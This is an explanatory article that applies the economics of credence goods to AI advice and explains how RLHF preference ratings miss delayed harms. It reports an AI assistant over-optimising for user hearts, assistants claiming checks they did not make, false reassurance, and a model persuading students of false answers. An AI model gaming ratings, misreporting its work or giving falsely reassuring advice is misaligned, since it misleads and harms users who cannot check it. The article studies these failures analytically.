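# Why preference feedback misses delayed harms from AI advice

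## What are credence goods, and what is preference feedback?

A credence good is a good or service where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often cannot judge it even after use. Medical treatment and car repair are the usual examples. Preference feedback consists of ratings or comparisons of AI answers, which developers use to train and evaluate assistants such as ChatGPT. Both ideas apply when people ask an assistant for advice about their health, their money or the people around them. Users usually rate such advice during the conversation or just after it, but the results of following it may take months to appear. Since the early 1970s, economists have studied clients who cannot check an expert's work, and their vocabulary fits this situation fairly well.

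### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can find out how good they are. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates the classes with clothes and wine. Clothes are a search good because a shopper can try on a coat and look at the seams before paying. Wine is an experience good because a buyer has to drink it to find out how good it is. A buyer who dislikes it buys something else next time.

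*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after repeated purchases. For example, a taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city knows that they arrived but cannot tell whether the driver took the shortest route, and ten more such rides would teach them very little. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) traces this difficulty to two conditions that the 1973 paper identified. Customers lack the expertise to assess which service they need, and it is cheaper for one person to both diagnose the problem and do the work, so the person who recommends the service also sells it.

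Credence goods differ from experience goods in more than how long buyers wait to learn the quality. A wine drinker values every improvement in quality and, at given prices, knows which quality to choose. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a repair stops gaining value for the client once it is sufficient, and that the client does not know where that point lies. Always buying the most thorough service would solve this problem but would mean a great deal of unnecessary work.

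Some economists use the term differently, for goods such as organic vegetables or dolphin-friendly tuna, where buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it. The first meaning matters more for advice, since people ask for advice mostly because they do not know what they need.

### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use the example of a car with a broken cooler to explain the ways an expert can wrong a client. The mechanic can replace either the gasket, which is a cheap seal, or the whole cooler.

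Undertreatment means the client gets less than they need, so the problem persists or returns. If a car needs a new cooler and the mechanic changes only the gasket, the cooler may hold for some days and then leak again. Overtreatment means the client gets more than they need, at a cost greater than the extra benefit, as when a new gasket would have been enough but the mechanic fits a new cooler. Overcharging means billing for, or claiming, work that nobody did, as when the mechanic changes the gasket and charges for a cooler. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste parts and labour. Overcharging at first only moves money from client to mechanic, but it does wider damage if people who fear it put off repairs or stop going to garages.

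The terms "undertreatment" and "overtreatment" only fit services that can be ranked from less to more, and many services can't be. An investment fund, for example, can be wrong for a saver without being too much or too little of anything. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer call such cases mistreatment. Much personal advice can be wrong in the same way.

What the client learns afterwards depends on what the expert did wrong. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that once the work is over, the client sees only whether the problem still exists. If it is gone, the client cannot tell whether the treatment was right or excessive. A car with a needless new cooler, for example, still runs perfectly well. In Chiu and Karni's terms, the client can judge whether the service was sufficient but not whether it was necessary.

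A returning problem is weaker evidence of undertreatment than it seems, although a visible failure such as a leaking cooler makes undertreatment look easier to catch. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) gives the example of a wisdom tooth that starts to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. The pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything. A client can therefore reasonably be satisfied after bad service or aggrieved after good service, given what the client can see.

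In an experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarise, one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. The researchers knew beforehand that the patient's teeth were sound, so they could count those 50 recommendations as wrong. An ordinary patient would not have known this, and would probably have left many of those appointments feeling well looked after.

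Clients can protect themselves a little by checking which service the expert provided, even if they can't tell whether they needed it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the old tip to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the boot of the car, which shows that the mechanic did replace something. Economists call this ability to check verifiability, and in theory it is one of the conditions that can keep experts honest.

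### How people rate AI answers

After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives and makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it further in several stages, called post-training. The stage that involves ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps: developers train a model that can follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with the reward model.

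The preferences come in several forms. Many chat applications put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer. A rater can also score a single answer from 1 to 5, with 5 for an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful. The most common way to collect training data is to have a hired rater compare two answers to the same request and mark a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. As Lambert notes, the winner need not be correct, because the rater still picks one when both answers are wrong.

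Ordinary users also make such comparisons when ChatGPT shows them two answers side by side or when they visit Arena, a public site for comparing models. Some developers use these comparisons only to evaluate models, not to train them.

Other signals require no deliberate rating. *WildReward* (2026) describes a way to infer satisfaction from a user's next message. A message that praises the answer and builds on it gets a positive label, while "Okay, next question" counts as neutral unless a check of the answer's quality supports a higher or lower label. That fallback matters for advice because a user who takes the advice and leaves may write nothing informative.

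Developers now get some of these judgements from a language model instead of a person, by showing it two answers and asking which is better. Lambert estimates that each AI judgement costs less than one cent, while a human one costs at least a dollar and sometimes more than ten. The book's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have low bias, while AI preferences are consistent but carry systematic biases into the trained model.

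Nearly all of this is interaction-time feedback, which people or judging models give before the advice has had its effects. Hired raters normally have no reason to follow the advice at all.

### From ratings to a changed assistant

A company cannot ask a person about each of the millions of answers that an assistant produces in training. It trains a reward model instead, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The standard version rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

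$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Taking the exponential of each score gives a positive strength, and the probability that people choose A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives A about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities. A high score therefore means that people would probably choose that answer over the others, but it doesn't measure how good the answer is on any fixed scale.

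To fit the scores, the developer feeds in pairs in which a rater has chosen one answer and rejected the other, and minimises the loss

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The loss is about 0.05 when the reward model scores the chosen answer three points higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 when the scores are reversed. Over thousands of pairs, the model learns which features of an answer predict that it will be chosen. The formula has no term for what happened to anyone afterwards.

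In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising hard for its scores tends to produce answers that score well for reasons unrelated to what people want.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process with real users of Meta's chatbot. Users could press on a message to leave a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The team built a set of one million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict the probability that an answer would receive one. This model was a yes-or-no classifier. The team used the Bradley-Terry method for a separate reward model for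 helpfulness, which was trained on comparisons by hired annotators. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts.

They then trained new assistants on helpfulness, safety and hearts together, and tested each version live on at least a million prompts. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger one raised it by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. The larger weight also reduced the helpfulness score more, and when the team optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending responses with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, so the team kept a separate safety reward.

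Meta's researchers also tested whether hearts were linked to continued use. A ten-percentage-point increase in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. This is decent evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction with the product, but it doesn't show whether the advice in those conversations worked, because people can happily return to an adviser who gives them bad advice.

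### What else shapes an assistant

Raters' preferences are now only one of the influences on how assistants behave. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of post-training and works largely on style and on preferences that are hard to write down. In mathematics and programming, developers can use a program to check a model's answers and reward the correct ones. Much of the data that teaches models to follow instructions is synthetic, meaning that other, often stronger, models wrote it.

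Written specifications also guide training. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, a list of principles. In the original method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a principle, and a model then chooses between pairs of answers by the same standard. This produces preference data without a human rater for each pair. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and has trained reasoning models to consult its safety policies. Developers also use rubrics, which are checklists for a particular request that an AI grader applies point by point.

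These tools could in principle supply knowledge that a rater lacks. A rubric for a question about chest pain can require the answer to mention emergency care, even if users prefer reassurance. Companies mostly keep secret how much weight each ingredient has in their commercial assistants. Lambert writes that even the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. Training for advice probably relies on preferences more than training for programming does, because no program can check whether someone should leave their job.

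### Delayed harm

A delayed harm is a loss that results from following advice and appears only after someone has rated the advice. If suggested code crashes on its first run and the user sees the crash before rating the answer, the harm is not delayed. A loss caused by bad luck rather than the advice does not count either, though it can be hard to tell which was the cause.

For example, a man of sixty might tell an assistant that he is always tired and that a blood test showed low iron. The assistant suggests iron tablets and changes to his diet, and he gives the answer a thumbs-up. The tablets help for a while. But his iron was low because a tumour in his bowel was slowly bleeding, and his doctors find it nine months later than they could have.

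As a financial example, suppose an American who is changing jobs asks an AI assistant whether to cash in an old workplace pension to pay off a credit card debt. The assistant recommends it and explains the steps clearly. She clears the debt within weeks and rates the advice highly. The following spring, she gets a tax bill and a penalty for early withdrawal. She also loses the growth the money would have earned by retirement, which is a larger loss but never appears on a bill.

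Harm from personal advice is even harder to trace. A student describes a quarrel with his sister, and the assistant takes his side and helps him write a message cutting off contact. He feels relieved and gives the response five stars. Two years later they are still not speaking. He regrets sending the message, but he can't find out whether a gentler one would have repaired the relationship.

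## When do experts mistreat clients who cannot check their work?

An expert who could cheat a client undetected does not always gain by it. The gain depends on prices, what the client can check and who bears the loss when a service fails. Early models of expert fraud made different assumptions about these conditions and often contradicted each other. In 2006, Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a simple model that reproduces most of the earlier results. Economists have since tested it in the laboratory and sent undercover clients to dentists, garages and insurance agents.

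### The model

A client has a problem that is either minor or major. The client cannot tell which, and knows only the probability $h$ that it is major. A cheap treatment, which costs the expert $c_L$, fixes only a minor problem. An expensive treatment, which costs $c_H$, fixes either. The client gets a value $v$ if the problem goes away and nothing if it stays. Events then follow in this order:

1. Each expert posts a price for the cheap treatment, $p_L$, and a price for the expensive one, $p_H$.
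2. The client looks at the prices and decides whether to visit an expert. Each visit costs the client $d$ in time and diagnosis fees.
3. The expert finds out for certain which problem the client has, and recommends a treatment.
4. The client accepts or goes elsewhere.
5. The expert carries out one of the treatments and charges one of the two prices.

The client ends up satisfied unless they have a major problem and get the cheap treatment.

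Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved that experts in this model treat every client correctly if three conditions hold. Clients must be alike, with the same $h$ and the same $v$. There must be either liability or verifiability. Clients must also be committed, meaning that whoever diagnoses the problem also treats it, which is realistic when diagnosis and repair are almost the same job, as with a broken part deep inside a gearbox. The experts care only about money, but when both treatments pay equally well, they choose the one the client needs.

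### Why verifiability leads to equal mark-ups

Under verifiability, an expert can charge only for the treatment they actually gave. The client still can't tell whether it was the right one, so a selfish expert gives whichever treatment has the larger mark-up, which is its price minus its cost. The expert has no reason to cheat only if

$$p_H-c_H=p_L-c_L$$

Suppose the cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the expensive one costs 6. Half of all problems are major, a repair is worth 10 to the client, and diagnosis is free. The table shows what happens under three pairs of prices if clients accept them.

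| Prices | Mark-ups | What the expert does | Client's average gain | Expert's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 9 | 3 and 3 | Gives the treatment the client needs | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 10 | 2 and 4 | Always gives the expensive treatment | 0 | 4 |
| 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | Always gives the cheap treatment | −1 | 4 |

Experts earn more by overtreating clients when the prices are 4 and 10, and by undertreating them when the prices are 6 and 8. In the second case, every client pays 6 but the treatment works for only half of them, so the average client gets a value of 5 and loses 1.

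The dishonest prices seem to earn the expert more, but only if clients fail to see through them. In the model, clients infer from the prices what the expert will do and adjust what they are willing to pay. A sole expert who always overtreats can charge at most 10 and earns 4. One who always undertreats can charge at most 5, because the treatment works only half the time, and earns 3. A sole expert with equal mark-ups can charge up to 8 and 12, and earns 6 whichever treatment clients need. Honest treatment wastes nothing, so there is more value to charge for. If several experts compete, they undercut each other until the prices fall to 2 and 6, and clients keep the gain.

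This reasoning holds only if clients know what each treatment costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is a very strong assumption. But they see something like equal mark-ups in garages that set a standard time for each job and charge one hourly rate, and in travel agents who earn about the same on every booking.

### Why liability leads to a uniform price

Suppose the expert is liable for solving the problem, but the client can't see which treatment was used. If the two treatments have different prices, the expert uses the cheaper one whenever it will fix the problem, but always bills for the expensive one. Clients expect this and consider only the higher price, so in effect both treatments have the same price.

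In the example, competing experts would charge everyone 4, the average cost of a correct treatment. They gain 2 on each minor problem and lose 2 on each major one. Overtreating a client would cost the expert an extra 4 without raising the bill. Liability rules out undertreatment, and experts can't overcharge because there is only one price.

Clients with both safeguards risk only overtreatment, which experts avoid as long as the mark-up on the expensive treatment is no larger than the mark-up on the cheap one. Prices of 6 and 8 are then harmless. A taxi fare with a fixed starting charge works in roughly the same way, because the driver collects the charge once per passenger and therefore has a reason to finish the trip and find another passenger.

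### What goes wrong when a condition fails

Without liability or verifiability, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Clients who foresee this will pay at most what a 50% chance of a repair is worth to them, which is 5 in the example. If that doesn't cover the expert's costs, or if either side has a better alternative, the market disappears.

When clients differ, an expert without competitors can treat some of them well and others badly. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that if some clients probably have a minor problem and others probably have a major one, the expert posts two sets of prices. The first has the same mark-up on both treatments and comes with an honest diagnosis. It attracts the clients who probably have a minor problem. The second offers the expensive treatment at a bargain price without a serious diagnosis. It attracts the clients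 who probably have a major problem, including some who need only the cheap treatment. If clients differ instead in how much they value a repair, the expert undertreats some of them. In the model, competition removes both problems because it drives mark-ups to zero.

If clients don't have to stay with the expert who diagnosed them, they can seek a second opinion. This does no harm under verifiability, but under liability alone it undermines the uniform price, because clients with minor problems pay 4 for a treatment that costs 2. If a second diagnosis costs less than 2, a rival can specialise in minor repairs and take those clients. Clients then try the cheap specialist first and move on if the problem turns out to be major. Everyone gets the right treatment, but many people pay for two diagnoses. Car owners do something similar when they try a backyard garage before going to a certified dealer.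 If a rule keeps experts from setting prices freely, the result can instead be overcharging, where experts sometimes call a minor problem major and clients sometimes refuse and go elsewhere.

Even where liability and verifiability exist, they protect clients incompletely. A badly repaired machine may run for a while before it fails, so liability has to last long enough to cover the failure. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that over a longer period the machine may also break down for unrelated reasons, and an owner with full cover has less reason to look after it. Liability is also hard to apply in medicine, because some illnesses have no sufficient treatment and a court can't easily establish whether a patient is still in pain. Verifiability is limited because the old part left in the boot as proof of a repair may have come from someone else's car, and many drivers could not tell an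 oil filter from an air filter.

### The laboratory test

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory in 2011 with 936 students, using the costs and values from the example above. Participants played in groups of four sellers and four clients for 16 rounds. In each round, the sellers posted prices and the clients decided whether to trade. Clients who did not trade and sellers without a client each earned 1.6 points. Clients saw their earnings after each round, so they knew immediately whether a treatment had worked.

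The researchers ran sixteen versions of the market. They varied whether sellers had to provide a sufficient treatment (liability), whether they had to charge for the treatment they gave (verifiability), whether clients could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether clients could choose among the four sellers. The table gives the results for the four basic versions, in which the computer paired anonymous sellers and clients at random.

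| | Neither safeguard | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of the possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment, among clients who needed the expensive treatment | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Overtreatment, among clients who needed the cheap treatment | 6% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Overcharging, among clients who needed and got the cheap treatment | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |

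In theory, either liability or verifiability alone should have produced all the possible gains, and a market with neither should have collapsed. Liability worked almost as well as predicted, but verifiability made no significant difference to trade or efficiency. The market with neither safeguard performed badly but survived.

Clients in the two versions without liability earned only about 1 point per round, so they would have earned more by never trading. They were slow to learn this because those who needed the cheap treatment couldn't be undertreated, and some sellers were honest. Clients traded again in the next round 57% of the time after a sufficient treatment, but only 32% of the time after undertreatment.

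Verifiability failed partly because sellers set prices that rewarded undertreatment. About 95% of price offers did this, and only about 4% had equal mark-ups. The most common offer was 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because they split the gains equally, at an average of 3 points each, if the seller treats every client correctly. But the seller earns 2 points more from the cheap treatment than from the expensive one.

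Even when sellers under verifiability did offer equal mark-ups, the overtreatment rate was 40%. The most common such prices were 4 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which earn the seller 2 points either way. A client with a minor problem gains 6 points from the cheap treatment but only 2 from the expensive one. A seller who dislikes earning less than the client can therefore equalize their earnings by overtreating, without giving up any points. In the model, by contrast, experts who earn the same either way provide the appropriate treatment.

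Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck investigated this explanation in a later experiment with 128 participants. *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) reports that fewer than a quarter of them acted purely to maximise their own earnings. Some were generous, and others were spiteful or disliked falling behind. Generous sellers explain why the market without safeguards did better than predicted: 27% of the sellers there gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Spiteful and envious sellers help explain why verifiability did worse than predicted. Liability is less sensitive to these differences because it makes undertreatment impossible, and when the client can't see which treatment was used, overtreatment costs the seller money without changing what the client pays.

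Students are not experts, but Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a repeat of the experiment with 96 car mechanics as sellers, which gave similar results. Liability raised efficiency, but verifiability did not. The mechanics overtreated more than students at first, perhaps out of professional habit, but the gap shrank as they played more rounds.

Competition was not an effective substitute for liability. When clients in the market without safeguards could choose among sellers, prices fell and the share of clients who traded rose from 45% to 73%. But undertreatment also rose, from 53% to 73%, and the market still achieved only 13% of the possible gains. Letting clients recognise sellers from earlier rounds did little to improve efficiency either.

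These results are strong evidence that preventing undertreatment matters, but weaker evidence about liability as courts apply it. The experiment enforced liability perfectly because the software did not let sellers provide too little treatment, so nobody had to notice a failure, prove its cause or sue. Clients also paid more for this protection, an average of 7.8 points per treatment under liability alone compared with 7.1 with neither safeguard.

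### What undercover clients found

Overtreatment was rare in the laboratory, but it seems to be common in medicine. Dulleck and colleagues suggest several reasons. Someone other than the doctor often sets the prices, and those prices may make larger treatments more profitable. Real diagnoses are uncertain, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit may overtreat to be safe. Insured patients also have less reason to object to the cost.

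To measure mistreatment outside the laboratory, researchers need to know what treatment a client needs, which an ordinary client does not know. In the study in which 50 of 180 Swiss dentists recommended unneeded treatment, the patient was a man in his twenties with a recent X-ray. According to The Journalist's Resource, he had one superficial cavity, which Swiss dental guidelines say a dentist should check again after a year and not fill.

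Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, also varied how wealthy and educated the patient appeared. In standard visits, dentists recommended unnecessary treatment less often when the patient seemed to have higher social status. Dentists with short waiting times were more likely to recommend it, possibly because they had empty appointments to fill. The number of dentists nearby made no significant difference. Some of the 50 dentists who recommended treatment may have sincerely preferred to fill a small cavity early, so the study measures unnecessary recommendations better than dishonesty.

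Researchers can be surer of the right answer when they create the fault themselves. In an experiment by the economist Henry Schneider, which Kerschbamer and Sutter summarise, a researcher took a car with a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing tail-light to garages and asked for a thorough inspection. In about 80% of the 91 visits, the mechanic missed at least one of the planted defects. In about 30%, the mechanic made completely unnecessary repairs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give a higher figure for the same experiment, saying that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. An ordinary driver who left with the coolant still low would probably not have known to complain.

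An expert can miss a defect through incompetence, so Kerschbamer and his colleagues chose a fault that was hard to misread. They bought identical refurbished computers and damaged a memory module in each, which produced a clear error message. They took the computers to 61 repair shops in Austria. Some customers only asked for a bill, while others also said they needed it for an insurance claim. The average price was €70 when customers didn't mention insurance and €129 when they did.

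Afterwards, the university's IT department opened the computers and compared the work with the bills. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that about two thirds of the increase came from overcharging for working time. The rest came from unnecessary repairs, which occurred only when the customer mentioned insurance. Three shops claimed the computer could not be repaired. Because the fault was the same everywhere and the researchers assigned the two scripts at random, differences in skill probably don't explain the higher bills.

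The best route across Athens changes with traffic from hour to hour, so the researchers sent three passengers by taxi to the same destination at almost the same time. One gave only the address in Greek, another also said in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English. All three carried GPS loggers. The researchers measured detours against the shortest of the three trips and calculated the correct fare from the official tariff.

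Over 348 rides, drivers took longer routes with passengers who said they were new to the city, whichever language they spoke. Overcharging depended more on whether the passenger seemed likely to know the tariff. Drivers overcharged English speakers on 23% of rides and Greek speakers on 6%. Detours typically cost passengers less than €1, while an inflated bill added about €3. Most drivers were honest even with foreigners they would probably never see again, so not every expert who can cheat unnoticed does so.

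German data on garages show a lower rate of overcharging. Rasch and Waibel used tests by the German Automobile Association, which recorded whether a garage had charged for a repair it did not perform. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, this happened in about 4.5% of cases. Garages with more competitors nearby overcharged less, and garages in financial trouble overcharged more. The measure excludes unnecessary repairs that garages did perform.

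Financial and insurance advisers can mistreat clients by recommending unsuitable products. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an audit by Mullainathan and colleagues, in which undercover clients found that financial advisers generally recommended products that served the advisers' interests, such as those with high commissions. In an Indian study by Anagol and colleagues, auditors asked agents for advice on life insurance. The agents recommended a suitable product in as few as 5% of cases and often steered customers towards products with higher commissions. The researchers could compare each recommendation with the customer's needs and the agent's commission, but a real customer often doesn't know which product is suitable or how much the agent earns from each.

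It is hard to tell whether experts respond to money or to what their clients want, since an insured patient may be happy to get a more expensive drug. An experiment by Lu, which Kerschbamer and Sutter summarise, separated the two motives. Doctors who expected to earn a share of the patient's spending on drugs wrote prescriptions that were 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors who expected the patient to buy the drugs elsewhere prescribed similarly for insured and uninsured patients. If the doctors had only been trying to please insured patients, both groups of doctors should have prescribed them more expensive drugs.

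Outside audits, clients who know more also seem to receive less treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This comparison is only suggestive, because doctors and their families may also differ from other people in their health or attitude to surgery.

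### How the same expert can profit from doing too little and too much

The garages in Schneider's experiment missed real defects and made unnecessary repairs. In the 2006 model, when clients can verify which treatment they received, an expert facing a given pair of prices can profit from overtreating or undertreating, but not both. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows how one expert can profit from both, by selling expensive treatments for minor problems and cheap ones for major problems.

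The model adds a second visit. Some experts are always honest, while the others maximise their profit, and clients can't tell them apart. Prices are fixed and the expensive treatment has the larger mark-up. A client whose problem persists can return to the same expert or find a new one, and returning takes less effort.

Suppose the mark-up is 1 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one. The expert earns 1 from a client with a minor problem by treating it honestly and 2 by overtreating it. From a client with a major problem, the expert earns 2 by giving the expensive treatment straight away, but 3 by trying the cheap one first, because the client then comes back and pays for the expensive one as well.

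By then the client realises that the expert has cheated them. They return anyway, because any expert would now recommend the expensive treatment and finding a new expert takes more effort. The low price also makes the first recommendation easier to accept, so Xu and colleagues call undertreatment a "hook". Some experts undertreat even in a version of the model where the returning client pays only the difference between the two prices, because a cheap recommendation is less likely to send the client elsewhere.

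Clients are most vulnerable when they have little idea how serious the problem is. Suppose half of the experts are honest, the two treatments are priced at 2 and 5, finding a new expert costs 1, and returning to a previous one is free. By the model's formulas, if the probability of a minor problem is between about 29% and 67%, every dishonest expert gives the wrong recommendation on the first visit and every client accepts it. Clients sometimes refuse the cheap treatment out of suspicion when the probability is lower, and the expensive one when it is higher. These refusals make experts somewhat more honest.

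A small increase in the share of honest experts can leave clients worse off when honest experts are rare and major problems are common. Clients become more willing to accept a cheap treatment, and dishonest experts take advantage of this. Resentment can protect clients, because deliberate undertreatment disappears from the model if experts know a client's history and clients would rather search again than return to an expert who had cheated them.

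Undertreating a client to sell them a second treatment also depends on the client noticing that the first one failed. Xu and colleagues consider cases where the client may notice too late to buy a second treatment, as when a company discovers its auditor's poor work only once it goes bankrupt. With mark-ups of 1 and 2, if clients fail to notice at least half the time, dishonest experts undertreat only when a minor problem is likely enough for clients to trust a cheap recommendation. Otherwise they treat major problems properly from the start. Hidden failures therefore weaken one motive for deliberate undertreatment, but a client who is undertreated may never go back for the treatment they need, and then bears the full loss.

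## Is AI advice a credence good?

A mechanic's most obvious reason to cheat is that some repairs pay better than others. An AI assistant lacks this reason because it usually costs the same whether it tells someone not to worry or to see a doctor. But its users are often in the same position as the mechanic's clients. They ask because they don't know what they need, and afterwards they may not be able to tell whether they got it.

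In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, the finance professor Pawan Jain calls financial advice a credence good for this reason. He imagines a retired 63-year-old woman who asks a chatbot when to claim her state pension and how to convert her retirement savings. The answer is calm and clear, and she follows it. But it may have ignored that her spouse is younger and in poor health, or that the conversion would raise her health insurance premiums two years later.

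Much of what assistants produce is easier to judge than a credence good. A user can run a short program, redo a sum, or compare a summary with a document they have read. A recipe is an experience good, which the user can judge after cooking it. The user's expertise also matters, since a doctor can spot bad medical advice that a patient would accept.

### How an assistant can mistreat a user

Reassurance or a quick answer from an assistant corresponds to the economists' cheap treatment, while a warning, careful questions or a referral to a professional corresponds to the expensive one.

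Undertreatment in AI advice means false reassurance or a missed referral. An AI might tell a woman whose calf hurts after a long flight that she has probably strained a muscle when she actually has a blood clot. A missed referral can happen even if everything in the answer is true. Jain considers missed referrals the greater danger in financial advice, because a confident answer removes the feeling that you should call someone.

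*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that this can happen even when the advice is informative and the user reasons perfectly. People look for more information only while it seems worth the trouble, and advice can make them stop too early. Suppose 100 people have a symptom, 15 of them are seriously ill, and each would see a doctor if the risk were above 10%. Without the assistant, all 100 go and the doctor finds all 15 illnesses. Suppose instead that the assistant warns 20 people, of whom 10 are ill, and reassures the other 80, of whom 5 are ill. Those 80 now face a risk of about 6%, so they skip the visit, and five illnesses go undiagnosed.

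Overtreatment means needless tests, excessive caution or needless repeat sessions. An assistant might recommend a scan for an ordinary headache, or tell someone with a mild sprain to avoid exercise for two months. It might also keep offering to explore a problem the user has already solved. A warning counts as overtreatment only if the risk was too small to justify the cost and worry, whether or not anything turned out to be wrong.

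An assistant overcharges when it claims checks it did not make, such as looking up this year's tax rules or testing the code. The user trusts the answer more because of the false claim, and may skip a check of their own. Some products protect against this by showing which searches the assistant ran. This provides some verifiability, but has the same weakness as the old part a mechanic leaves in the boot of the car. A list of web pages proves that the assistant found something, but not that it used the pages properly.

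Other bad advice is mistreatment in Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's sense, as when an assistant tells someone to wait who should have apologised.

### Who can see the harm

Users notice some harms late, such as when a tax audit leads to a penalty or a program fails the first time a customer enters an unusual date. Jain cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by the company Pearl.com, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following an AI chatbot's financial advice. He thinks this is probably an undercount, because people can report only the losses they noticed. But some respondents may have blamed the chatbot for losses caused by bad luck.

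Other harms show only when someone compares groups. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write the prompts they would use to get advice on spending and investing. The researchers gave these prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of people who followed its answers every year. Women's prompts led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than men's, mostly because the model recommended holding fewer shares. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) puts the gap at nearly $60,000, while Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* puts it at roughly $50,000.

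About two thirds of the difference in recommended shares came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical prompts. No single user could detect the difference, because an investor's wealth can change by 4% in a bad week. The comparison also can't show whether the difference is harmful. Choukhmane points out that men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk, so some difference in advice may be reasonable.

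Users never recognise some harms. Someone who has a needless scan gets a clear result and feels relieved. A couple who separate on an assistant's advice can't find out how staying together would have gone.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in terms of feedback. In real life, feedback on advice may come late, depend on many other causes, or never come at all. In their experiments, students got no feedback. They answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The model was right on all of the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student.

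When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% of those with the reliable adviser accepted its fifth answer, compared with 61% of those with the unreliable one. Without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. In a later experiment, the model always argued for a false answer on the last question, which the student had already answered correctly and with confidence. With feedback, the reliable adviser persuaded 67% of students and the unreliable one 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

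Even without feedback, people with some knowledge of a subject can catch some errors. On the students' first question, which was one they felt sure about, the model persuaded 88% of them when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. But users often ask about things they know little about, and few of them receive the correct answers afterwards.

### From code to relationships

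The table places four kinds of advice on this scale, starting with the easiest to check.

| Advice | What the user can check at once | What may come to light late | What only a comparison of groups shows | What the user may never recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Whether the program runs and passes a test | A security flaw | Whether assisted teams ship more faults | A simpler design that would have worked as well |
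| Tax | Whether the figures add up | A penalty after an audit | Whether some groups of users overpay | A deduction they could have claimed |
| Medical | Basic facts, against a trusted source | An illness that gets worse | Whether users get diagnoses later than other people | A test they did not need |
| Relationships | The tone of a drafted message | A friend's resentment | Whether users break off more relationships | A reconciliation that other advice would have brought about |

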